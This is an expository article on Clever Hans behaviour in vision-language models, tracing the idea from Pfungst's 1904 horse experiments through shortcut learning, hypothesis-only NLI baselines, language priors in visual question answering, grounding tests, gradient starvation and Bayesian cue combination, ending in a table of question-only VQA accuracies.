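# Clever Hans behaviour in multimodal models: answering from the words instead of the image

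## From the horse Clever Hans to models that answer questions about images

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. One of its standard tasks is visual question answering (VQA), in which it answers a question about an image. Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse, means that the model gets the answer from linguistic cues in the question, the answer options or patterns in the dataset, instead of from the image. This behaviour is hard to notice because the answer may well be right, and a test score measures only how many answers are right, not how the model reached them.

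### The horse and the experiments of 1904

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who exhibited him in a Berlin courtyard. The horse answered questions by tapping a hoof. He added and multiplied, gave the date of any day in the calendar, and spelled words using a table that gave each letter a row number and a place number. He also answered questions about pictures. When someone held up a picture of a horse at a manger and asked what it represented, Hans tapped out "Pferd" (horse) and then "Krippe" (manger). In September 1904 a commission of thirteen, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for deliberate trickery and found none. Hans also answered strangers while his master was away, which gave the commission some reason for confidence.

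Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), described the experiments that settled the matter, which ran from 13 October to 29 November 1904. One thing he varied was whether the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst showed the horse cards with numerals on them, sometimes without anyone present seeing the card. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of the 42 tests where the questioner knew it, and in 8% of the 49 tests where the questioner did not. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test, so fatigue or unwillingness could not explain the failures. For arithmetic, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a different number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right.

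Pfungst also varied whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans wore large blinders while the questioner stood beside him, out of view, and then stepped forward into view and asked the same question again. Hans answered correctly 89% of 56 times when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 times when he could not. In eleven further tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner. The blinders stayed on throughout, so discomfort could not explain the difference. Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, their heads jerked up slightly, without their knowing it, and Hans stopped. As far as Pfungst could tell, the horse never looked at the objects he was supposed to count or the words he was supposed to read.

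Two mishaps in these experiments matter as much as the successes. Von Osten's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could say whether Hans had peered round them. Anyone who combined those tests with the ones in which Hans certainly did not see the questioner would have found about half the answers right and concluded that he did not need to see the questioner. In another series, Hans gave the correct day of the week for 4 of 14 dates although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing by, happened to know those four.

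Thousands of spectators had watched Hans answer correctly, but their observations fitted equally well with the hypothesis that he could do arithmetic and the hypothesis that he could read people. More correct answers under the same conditions would not have shown which was right. Pfungst made progress by setting up conditions in which the two hypotheses predicted different results. The small blinders and the helpful keeper also show that changing the conditions tests a hypothesis only if the change really removes the cue.

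Hans ignored the problem and relied on what he saw the questioner do, whereas a vision-language model (VLM) that behaves like Hans ignores the image and relies on the words. The logic of the test is the same in both cases.

### How the name came into machine learning

Researchers in several areas of machine learning have borrowed the story of Clever Hans. Bob Sturm, who studied systems that classify music, began in 2014 to call a system a "horse" if it only appears to solve its problem. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) analysed a highly accurate classifier of ballroom dance recordings to find out what caused its accuracy, and argued that agreement with a dataset's labels is poor evidence of musical knowledge. Researchers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, named a software library CleverHans. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recommended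 it for testing defences.

The case people now usually cite involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local features of an image statistically. Both had excellent accuracy on the usual test images, including those of horses. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the classifier's score for an image, f(x), among its pixels. Each pixel p receives a relevance R_p, and the relevances add up to the score (Σ R_p = f(x)). Plotted over the image, they form a heatmap of what counted towards the decision.

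The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. A heatmap only suggests an explanation, so Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the conditions, as Pfungst had done. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) later found that the same tag attracted high scores in a different kind of model, one trained to pick out horse pictures as anomalies.

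The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so software padded the others at the edges, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. Automatically grouping the heatmaps revealed that the network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The team had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty categories by hand. So even when a good method shows that a model doesn't rely on one suspected cue, the model may still rely on others.

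Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, group such cases as shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that perform well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind. When they moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about their form.

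At least three rules fit the training images: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those images marks shape as the rule the experimenters wanted. The usual test can't separate the rules either, because researchers normally split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, and any regularity in the collection then appears in both. Only test data that differ systematically from the training data can separate them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from the hospitals it had learned from but much less well on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. Adapting a rule from animal psychology, they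 recommend that researchers not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result.

Many writers use "Clever Hans behaviour" to mean any reliance on a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, equates the two and notes that Clever Hans behaviour is seldom formally defined. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) applies the name to clinical speech recordings, and cites a classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments alone. In this broad sense, a source tag, a blue border and a silence are all Clever Hans cues. For models that read text alongside images, a narrower sense, in which the cue is linguistic, is more useful.

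### A precedent with text alone

The narrower kind of cue has a well-documented history in natural language inference, a task that involves no images. A system gets two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The task is designed to require comparing the two sentences, so a system that sees only the second should do little better than one that always picks the most common label.

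In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the second sentence of each pair in SNLI, a large dataset of labelled sentence pairs. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

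The way people made the data explains this. Crowd workers read a first sentence, which in SNLI was an image caption, and wrote a second sentence for each label. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation, so words like "nobody" and "never" signalled contradiction. So did "cat", probably because so many captions described dogs. To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a cause, which made neutral sentences longer. Patterns like these, which come from how people made a dataset and are enough to reveal the answers, are called dataset artefacts.

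Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their classifier, again given only the second sentence, was more accurate than always choosing the most common label on six of them. On SNLI it scored 69.0% against 34.3%. On one dataset it reached 86.6%, above the best published result for systems given both sentences (80.6%). It gained nothing on the other four, so artefacts depend on the dataset and are not inevitable in the task.

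A score from the second sentence alone can prove that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a system given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence of such use by dividing the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their one-sentence classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts, and the drop supports that conclusion. But 72.7% is also about twice what guessing would give, so the system was probably using the first sentence as well as the shortcut.

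These results are from 2018 and concern classifiers far simpler than current models, but the method is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also trains a model on second sentences alone, now to reduce artefacts. The same idea can be applied to images by replacing the first sentence with the picture.

### How a VLM takes in an image and a question

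A typical VLM has three main parts, a design that the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as standard. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built a VLM whose parts are unusually easy to tell apart.

The image encoder comes first. It divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. Then a small network called the projector converts each patch embedding into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted patches followed by the words of the question, treats the whole as one sequence, and produces an answer piece by piece. In symbols, if x is the image, q the question and a the answer, then

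p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)]),

where Z stands for the converted patches, emb(q) for the embedded words of the question, the square brackets for placing one after the other, and f for the language model.

In the system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. They trained only the projector and kept the encoder and the language model, which had learned only from text, fixed. The makers of most current VLMs adjust the encoder and the language model together. The proportions in this example are extreme, but in VLMs generally, a language model produces the answer, and it can do so whether or not the patches contribute anything. The probability it assigns to each possible answer given only the question, p(a | q), is called the language prior. For example,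 a model asked for the colour of a banana can favour "yellow" without a picture.

VQA items come in two forms. For an image of a kitchen table with a bowl of pears, an open question might be "What fruit is in the bowl?", and the model has to produce the answer "pears" itself. In the multiple-choice form, the model picks from options such as apples, pears, oranges and lemons. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, which is called the chance level. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of the task in *VQA*, released about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images, and thought that success would require detailed understanding of the image.

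Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but the answer options add text that can contain extra cues. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), an early survey, reports that on the Visual7W dataset, a system given only the answer options, without the question or the image, did about as well as baseline systems that had both.

### Three shortcuts

In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) distinguish three shortcuts a model can take instead of reading an image. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, wrote questions about them with the help of a VLM, and tested models on 1,500 of the diagrams. They chose Wikipedia because VLMs have probably been trained on many of its diagrams, which makes shortcuts easy to take.

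In the visual-memorisation shortcut, a model answers from a picture it memorised in training. Suppose a model is shown a much-copied diagram of the water cycle and asked "What colour is the arrow for evaporation?" If the diagram appeared many times in its training data, the model may recognise it and give the memorised colour, say red. General knowledge would not be enough to answer, since the illustrator could have chosen any colour. A model relying on this shortcut uses the image only to identify the diagram, so it would still answer "red" if someone recoloured the arrow green.

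A model using the knowledge-recall shortcut answers from facts about the world. Asked "Which planet in the diagram is nearest the Sun?" about a diagram of the solar system, it can answer "Mercury" without locating anything in the drawing. It may have recognized that the diagram shows planets, which the definition by Chi and colleagues allows, but it has not used the diagram to find the answer. Swapping Mercury and Venus in the drawing would reveal the shortcut, because the model would still answer "Mercury".

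In the strict sense, the Clever Hans shortcut uses surface patterns in the question or the options. For example, a question about a chart of museum visits might ask "What does the dotted line show?", with the options "cost", "noise", "the average number of visitors over the whole period" and "error". A model can guess the answer without the chart or any knowledge of museums, because the third option is longer and more carefully worded than the rest, and people who write tests tend to take more trouble over the right answer.

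Chi and colleagues give a real example of the last kind. They gave a VLM a blank image and asked which colour stood for the television channel ITV4 in a graph. The model wrote that it had no key to the graph but that ITV4 would probably have a colour distinct from those of the other channels, then chose teal, which was correct. One correct answer is weak evidence, since one guess in four would succeed anyway. The evidence has to come from success rates over many questions, and from these Chi and colleagues judged the Clever Hans shortcut the most serious of the three.

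The second and third shortcuts are harder to tell apart than these examples suggest. A model that answers "yellow" for the banana may be using a fact about bananas or the frequency of "yellow" in the answers it learned from, and the output is the same either way. Poliak and colleagues had met the same difficulty with sentences. They thought background knowledge about the world might be a legitimate part of understanding language, and learned irregularities in a dataset much less so, but a model can use either to do well on a test that hides the first sentence.

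Tests that hide the image also leave it unclear whether a model answers from knowledge or from clues in the wording. On MMMU, a collection of exam questions with images, Lee and colleagues' system scored 36.7% in accounting without the image and 56.7% with it. The accounting images contain figures that the questions do not repeat. In art, the system scored 63.3% without the image and 56.7% with it. Lee and colleagues attribute the art result to knowledge, which is plausible, but helpful wording in the answer options could also explain that result.

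For this reason many authors do not separate the two, and use "language prior" or "textual prior" for both. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models that answer as if they could see an image they were never given, lists textual priors and dataset regularities as possible sources of these answers. A single term is convenient when an experiment cannot tell the sources apart, but the distinction has practical consequences. Knowledge about planets gives right answers for any accurate diagram of the solar system, and goes wrong only where the diagram departs from the facts. A habit of picking the longest option stops working once the options are similar in length.

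Object hallucination, in which a VLM reports an object that is absent from the image, differs from the shortcuts above. A hallucination is defined by its false content, whereas a shortcut is a way of reaching an answer, and that answer is often true. The two can share a cause. A model that has learned to expect forks in kitchens may report one in every kitchen image. An evaluator records a hallucination when the image has no fork and a correct answer when it has one, though the model may have reached both answers in the same way.

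## What it means to use the image, and why training may not require it

An answer is visually grounded if it depends on the relevant content of the image shown. Researchers test for this dependence by removing, swapping or editing the image and observing how the model behaves. They use at least four criteria, each stricter than the one before.

### Four criteria for visual grounding

The weakest criterion for using the image is that accuracy rises when the model gets it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of VLMs that grade other models' answers, defines an Image Reliance Score as accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it.

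That difference is easy to compute but hard to interpret. A model might decline to answer whenever the image is missing and give the most common answer whenever there is any image. If the most common answer is right 87% of the time, adding the images raises the model's accuracy from 0 to 87%, even though the content of the images doesn't affect its answers. A small difference is ambiguous too. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions from ten collections, with and without the images. The images raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by only about one point, to 43%, on a collection of difficult medical questions. The small gain could mean that the medical images add little to the questions or that the models read them badly, and the accuracies don't show which.

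A stricter criterion is that the answer changes when the image changes. The imaginary model fails this test because it gives the same answer for every image. The test needs a counterfactual image, one changed or swapped so that the right answer to the same question changes. Swapping one photograph of a yellow banana for another would not test this, because the right answer would still be "yellow".

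A changed answer may still be wrong. Suppose someone recolours the banana purple, and a model that said "yellow" before now says "green". The image affects its answer, but the model has not read the colour. The third criterion is therefore that the answer changes towards what the new image shows. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports such changes on synthetic tasks. Before the model had stated the details it needed, the researchers replaced the internal values it had computed from the image with values for a counterfactual image. Its answers shifted towards the counterfactual content.

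The fourth criterion is that the answer depends on the relevant region of the image. The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag shows why this is a separate requirement. If someone swaps a tagged horse photograph for an untagged photograph of a car, its answer correctly changes from "horse" to "car", but because the tag is missing. A VLM asked "Is it raining?" could pass in the same way by detecting umbrellas.

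*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) makes the region criterion measurable for models that take an image as a list of detected objects. The model answers each question three times: with all the objects, with only those that people marked as relevant, and with only the irrelevant ones. It counts as well grounded on that question if its answer stays the same with only the relevant objects but changes with only the irrelevant ones. The test doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so a model can be well grounded and wrong.

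Weaker evidence about which image regions a model uses is easy to misread. A measurement of grounding is useful only if it captures what the model relied on, which *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) calls faithfulness. The paper cites experiments in which altering the input gave more faithful measurements than reading off attention, the weights a model places on different parts of its input. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) describe training methods that steered a model's attention to the regions people considered relevant and raised scores on a test with altered answer frequencies. Other researchers then found that steering attention to random regions worked at least as well.

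Some questions also have no relevant region. A correct "no" to "Is there a dog?" depends on the whole photograph. When there is a relevant region, a careful edit can test direction and region together. If someone recolours only the banana and the model's answer changes to the new colour, the answer depends on the banana.

### What ignoring the image costs in training

Developers don't train VLMs on any of these criteria. They usually train a model to lower its cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −log of the probability the model gave to the right answer. In base 2, the loss is 1 bit when that probability is one half and 0 bits when it is 1. Ahmed and colleagues asked how much lower this loss is for a model that uses the image than for the best model that ignores it.

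Their answer rests on two quantities from information theory. H(A|Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer A for someone who knows the question Q and how often each answer occurs. H(A|Q,V) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also sees the image V. The difference,

I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V),

is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. It is a property of the data, whatever model someone trains on them.

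A separate quantity, G, describes the model. Take two images, V and V′, drawn independently from those that accompany the same question, and compare the model's answer probabilities for each:

G(θ) = E[ KL( p_θ(·|Q,V) ‖ p_θ(·|Q,V′) ) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, E for an average over questions and images, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, so G is zero exactly when the model gives the same answer probabilities whatever the image.

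Ahmed and colleagues call G the model's grounding, but it measures only whether answers change with the image, which is the second criterion. A model that gave the opposite of the correct answer to every yes/no question would have the same G as one that got them all right. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) uses a similar divergence to measure how much each piece of a model's output depends on the image, and relates it to mutual information under the model's own probabilities. Such measures capture how much the image affects the output, whereas I(A;V|Q) is how much the image could help answer the question.

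Proposition 1 of Ahmed and colleagues links the two. Among all models with G = 0, let θ_text be the one with the lowest loss L, and let θ* be the best model of any kind. Then

L(θ_text) − L(θ*) = I(A;V|Q).

To prove this, suppose the true answer probabilities in some situation are p and a model gives r. Its average loss is H(p) + KL(p‖r). The divergence is never negative and is zero only when r = p, so a model does best by giving the true probabilities. If it can use both question and image, its best choice is p(a|q,v), with loss H(A|Q,V). If it has to give the same probabilities for every image, its best choice is p(a|q), the language prior, with loss H(A|Q). Subtracting the first loss from the second gives the result.

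Take a yes/no question whose answer is "yes" 87 times in 100, and suppose the image always settles it. The best model that uses the image then loses nothing. The best model that ignores it gives "yes" a probability of 0.87. It loses −log₂ 0.87, or about 0.20 bits, each time the answer is "yes", and −log₂ 0.13, or about 2.94 bits, each time it is "no". The average is

0.87 × 0.20 + 0.13 × 2.94 ≈ 0.56 bits per question.

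Ignoring the image would add 1 bit to the average loss if the two answers were equally common, but only 0.08 bits if "yes" were right 99 times in 100.

Half a bit is a substantial penalty, and even 0.08 bits is above zero, so a model trained to the lowest possible loss would use the image in each of these cases. The proposition shows that the incentive to use images is exactly as large as the information they add, which can be very small. A small average penalty can also hide questions that depend entirely on the image. Suppose the words settle nine questions in ten, and the tenth is an evenly balanced yes/no question that only the image can settle. Ignoring the images adds just 0.1 bits per question to the average loss, but the model has to guess on one question in ten.

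How small I(A;V|Q) is in real training data is an empirical question that the accuracy gains measured by Ahmed and colleagues do not answer. As they point out, an accuracy gain depends on the particular model and on how often guesses succeed. Even for a perfect model, the accuracy gain is not proportional to I(A;V|Q). When "yes" is right 87% of the time, the image adds 13 percentage points of accuracy and 0.56 bits of information. When the answers are balanced, it adds 50 points and 1 bit, so the accuracy gain is nearly four times as large but the information is less than twice as large.

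The proof also assumes a model that can represent any set of answer probabilities, and it concerns the loss over the whole data distribution, whereas real models learn from finite samples. More importantly, as Ahmed and colleagues add, the proof shows that the loss cannot rule out a nearly optimal model that ignores the image, but not that training selects one.

### Answers when there is no image

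Ahmed and colleagues' second proposition concerns inputs that ordinary training data do not contain. In those data, every question comes with the image it is about, so training never evaluates the model's answer to a blank or unrelated image. They prove that two models can behave identically on all the training data and have exactly the same loss, even though one declines to answer when the image is blank and the other describes a picture that isn't there.

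The rest of Proposition 2 is conditional. They suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging its answers over the images it has learned to expect with the question:

p_θ(a|q,∅) = ∫ p_θ(a|q,v) p̂(v|q) dv ≈ p_θ(a|q,v*).

The symbol ∅ stands for the missing image, p̂(v|q) for the learned expectation about which images go with question q, and v* for the most likely of them. The model answers as if it had filled in a likely picture. In one example, an unmodified VLM was given a blank image and asked where the colon was most prominent. It replied that the colon appeared most prominent in the upper right quadrant. A confident answer like this, describing an image the model was never given, is called a mirage.

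The supposition would also explain what mirages tend to contain. People collect images and ask questions about them because the images show something noteworthy. A medical scan that the model fills in would then be more likely to show disease than scans in general. But the colon example fits a simpler account equally well, in which the model has learned what wording usually follows such a question and fills in nothing resembling an image.

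The two halves of the formula can also give different predictions. For the question whose answer is "yes" 87 times in 100, averaging over the expected images gives "yes" a probability of 0.87, which is the language prior. Using only the most likely image, for which the answer is "yes", gives a probability close to 1. The two agree only if the expected images are nearly all alike, which Ahmed and colleagues assume in the last step.

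Proposition 2 can hold even for a model that uses images well. A model that read every real image perfectly would be just as untrained on blank ones, so it could also produce mirages. A model that answers confidently without an image may therefore still use the images it does get.

### Why a strong language model tilts learning towards text

If the loss permits both kinds of model, training determines which one emerges. Ahmed and colleagues appeal to an effect called gradient starvation to argue that training favours text, because a VLM usually starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text.

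A network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. With cross-entropy loss, the size of each adjustment depends on the remaining error, which is the gap between 1 and the probability the network gave to the right answer. Once the network can predict most answers well from one feature of the input, little error remains for it to learn from about other features.

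A small model shows the size of the effect. Let its score for "yes" be b + w·u, where b comes from the question, u is +1 if the image shows a "yes" and −1 if it shows a "no", and w is the weight on the image, which starts at zero. The score is converted to a probability in the usual way, by the logistic function. If b is also zero, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, its error is 0.5 on every example, and the average push on w is 0.5. Now suppose the model has already learned from the words that "yes" is right 87% of the time. Its error is 0.13 when the answer is "yes" and 0.87 when it is "no", so the average push on w is

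0.87 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.23.

The language prior has cut the initial push by more than half. If "yes" were right 99% of the time, the push would fall to about 0.02, and the image weight would still grow, but far more slowly at first.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In one experiment, the researchers made all the dog pictures in a training set brighter and all the cat pictures darker, then tested the trained network on unaltered pictures. The network had learned to rely on brightness at the expense of other features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) later defined the idea formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first in the data reduces the fully trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a two-class task with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled,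 when the network is so wide that it behaves almost linearly in its parameters.

The paper also describes an ordinary small network trained to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to divide them, it used only the horizontal one. Longer training and several standard remedies for overfitting made no difference.

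These results concern features that a network learns together from the start. In a VLM one source of information has a head start, which the theorem doesn't cover, so Ahmed and colleagues extend the idea by analogy. In an experiment closer to that situation, Xie and Alanwar (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026) trained a model to control a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of ten tasks, so the square and the instruction both identified the task. At test time they paired the square for one task with the instruction for another. The robot carried out the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar conclude that the model never learned the square because its language pathway already fitted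 the data.

The square added nothing to the instruction, so the model could ignore it without doing worse, which is the extreme case of Proposition 1. The experiment shows that a head start can determine which of two sufficient cues a model uses. It does not show what happens when the image contains information that the words lack. The bias also does not always favour language. In another set of scenes, where the layout of objects already identified the task, a model of the same type almost never followed an instruction that conflicted with the layout. The effect was weaker in a second family of robot models. Models seem to neglect the input that adds little to what they can already predict, and in VQA that is often the image.

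### When relying on the prior is rational

Relying on text is not always a defect, because there is a good case for using prior knowledge when answering a question about an image. Most roses are red, and a person asked the colour of a rose in a dim photograph would be sensible to take that into account. *Gradient Starvation* similarly notes that ignoring weaker features can protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature in training is also the dominant one in use.

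Kervadec and colleagues accept much of this argument. They object to tests that artificially change how often each answer occurs between training and testing, because such changes don't reflect tendencies in the world, and a model built to cope with them may do worse in practice. They kept the natural frequencies and scored common and rare answers separately within groups of similar questions, such as those about the colour of roses. When a rose is blue, the prior favours the wrong answer, so the model has to use the image to answer correctly.

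Scoring the rarest answers separately shows a difference that total accuracy hides. Kervadec and colleagues trained the same type of model on two versions of a dataset, one with its answer frequencies partly evened out and one without. Total accuracy was almost the same, at 60.7% for the more balanced version and 59.8% for the other, but accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% and 18.3%. The prior lowered accuracy only slightly on average, and mostly in the unusual cases.

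The ideal observer is the standard mathematical answer to how far to trust a prior against an image. It combines all its information as probability theory prescribes. To estimate a quantity, it weights each source by its reliability, measured as one over the variance of its errors. Suppose a caption suggests a crowd of 40 people, with a typical error of 10, and a count from the photograph gives 60, with a typical error of 5. The reliabilities are 1/100 and 1/25, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the best estimate is 56. People do something similar when they judge an object by sight and touch, as Xie and Alanwar note in their review. They rely more on touch when vision becomes noisy.

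For a choice between two answers, a₁ and a₂, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, write the rule in terms of log-odds. With a question q, an accompanying text t and an image v,

log [P(a₁|t,v,q) / P(a₂|t,v,q)] = log [P(t|a₁,q) / P(t|a₂,q)] + log [P(v|a₁,q) / P(v|a₂,q)] + log [P(a₁|q) / P(a₂|q)].

The terms on the right are the evidence from the text, the evidence from the image, and the prior. Adding them is correct only if the text and image are independent given the answer. If someone had written the text by looking at the same blurred image, for example, adding them would count the same evidence twice.

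Without accompanying text, a model has only the image and the prior to go on. In the earlier question, the answer is "yes" 87 times in 100, so the prior odds are about 6.7 to 1. If a blurred image is twice as likely under "no" as under "yes", the odds fall to about 3.3 to 1. "Yes" still has a probability of 77%, so it is sound to answer "yes" even though the image favours "no". If a sharp image is a hundred times as likely under "no", the probability of "yes" falls to 6%, and a model that still answers "yes" is at fault.

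The rule also distinguishes strong evidence from evidence given too much weight. A model may follow a text because the text is clearer than the image or because the model gives text too much weight, and a single conflict between the two cannot show which. Barua and colleagues multiply the text and image evidence by weights that equal 1 for an ideal observer. In their tests, VLMs could follow the text even while weighting the image more heavily. Accuracy on text does not guarantee good weighting either. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) found in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* that GPT-5 Mini was perfectly accurate on text but combined visual cues inefficiently.

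A further complication is that the language model receives the image only through an encoder. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) works out the limiting case. If the encoder's output z carries no information about the answer once the question is known, then P(z|A,Q) = P(z|Q), and Bayes' rule gives

P(A|z,Q) = P(z|A,Q) P(A|Q) / P(z|Q) = P(A|Q).

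Relying on the prior is then the best the language model can do with the input it receives. If the original image was clear, the system as a whole is still at fault, and the remedy is a better encoder.

Combining the prior with the image makes sense only if the image is relevant to the question. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, studied a corresponding problem in people. Nineteen volunteers saw flashes and heard tones, often at the same moment but in different places, and reported where each came from. They perceived the tone as closer to the flash than it was, but this effect weakened as the distance between the two grew. An ideal-observer model that also estimated whether the flash and tone had a common cause predicted the responses closely, and much better than one that always merged them. By the same reasoning, a multimodal model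 that receives a blank image, or a scan of the wrong body part, should first detect that the image is irrelevant to the question. The prior may still justify a guess about the patient, though not a description of the scan.

The prior can also be wrong, if it reflects dataset artefacts or frequencies that don't hold where people use the model. Even an accurate prior can mislead someone who wants independent evidence from the image. If a model says "yes" because a condition is common, a doctor who already knows the condition is common and treats the answer as a finding from the scan counts the same fact twice.

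## What the questions alone give away: answer counts and text-only models

The simplest way to look for linguistic cues is to leave out the images. A researcher can count which answers go with which kinds of question, or train a text-only model and test it, still without images, on new questions. Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues ran similar tests on sentence pairs by hiding the first sentence, which is equivalent to hiding the image in VQA.

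### What a text-only score measures

Suppose someone knew exactly how often each answer a goes with each question q, where q includes any answer options. Without images, the best strategy would be to give the most frequent answer to each question. Its accuracy would be

E_q[ max_a p(a|q) ],

the probability of the most likely answer, averaged over questions. No text-only rule can do better in the long run, so the score of any particular rule is a lower bound on what the text gives away. If "tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", then those three words give away at least 41% of the answers. The full question may give away more, for instance by mentioning a wave or a bat. A low score is much less informative, because the model may have been too weak, or had too little training, to find the cues.

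A text-only model's loss also puts an upper limit on how much information the images can add about the answers. Its average cross-entropy loss on new questions can't be lower than H(A|Q), and the images can't remove more uncertainty than H(A|Q). If the text-only loss is 0.3 bits per question, the images add at most 0.3 bits, so a VLM trained on those data could ignore them and still come within 0.3 bits per question of the lowest possible loss.

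As with the sentence pairs, all of this describes the dataset and not how any VLM answers.

### The first VQA dataset

Agrawal and colleagues tried to keep such cues out of the first large VQA dataset. They showed crowd workers an image and asked them to stump an imaginary smart robot with a question that any person could easily answer while looking at the scene. They also told workers to ask only questions that couldn't be answered without the image. Ten other people then answered each question. An answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten had given it, and partial marks if one or two had.

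A model could often guess the answer from the first few words of the question. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) reported in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting with "How many". Answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question scored 87% on questions starting with "Do you see a", and "yes" was the answer 98% of the time for those starting with "Is there a clock".

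A model trained on the questions can combine many such regularities. In tests by Goyal and colleagues on the original dataset, always answering "yes", the most common answer, scored 27.4%, and a neural network that received only the question scored 48.2%. Three models that also received the image scored 54.4%, 57.1% and 60.4%, about 6 to 12 percentage points more than the question-only network.

The ratio of 48.2 to 60.4 doesn't show that the best model got four fifths of its right answers from the words, because it may have used the image on many questions that the text-only network also got right. People who saw the images scored 83.3% in the study by Agrawal and colleagues, so despite the small gain, the images had a great deal to offer that the image-reading models of 2015 and 2016 missed.

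Agrawal and colleagues also asked people to answer without the image, so human accuracy can be compared with that of the text-only network. The accuracies below are percentages for four common question openings.

| Question starts with | People, question only | Model, question only | Model, question and image | People, question and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there" | 72.5 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 96.4 |
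| "How many" | 30.5 | 43.8 | 40.3 | 86.3 |
| "What color" | 28.7 | 33.4 | 43.5 | 86.1 |
| "What is" | 16.9 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 73.7 |

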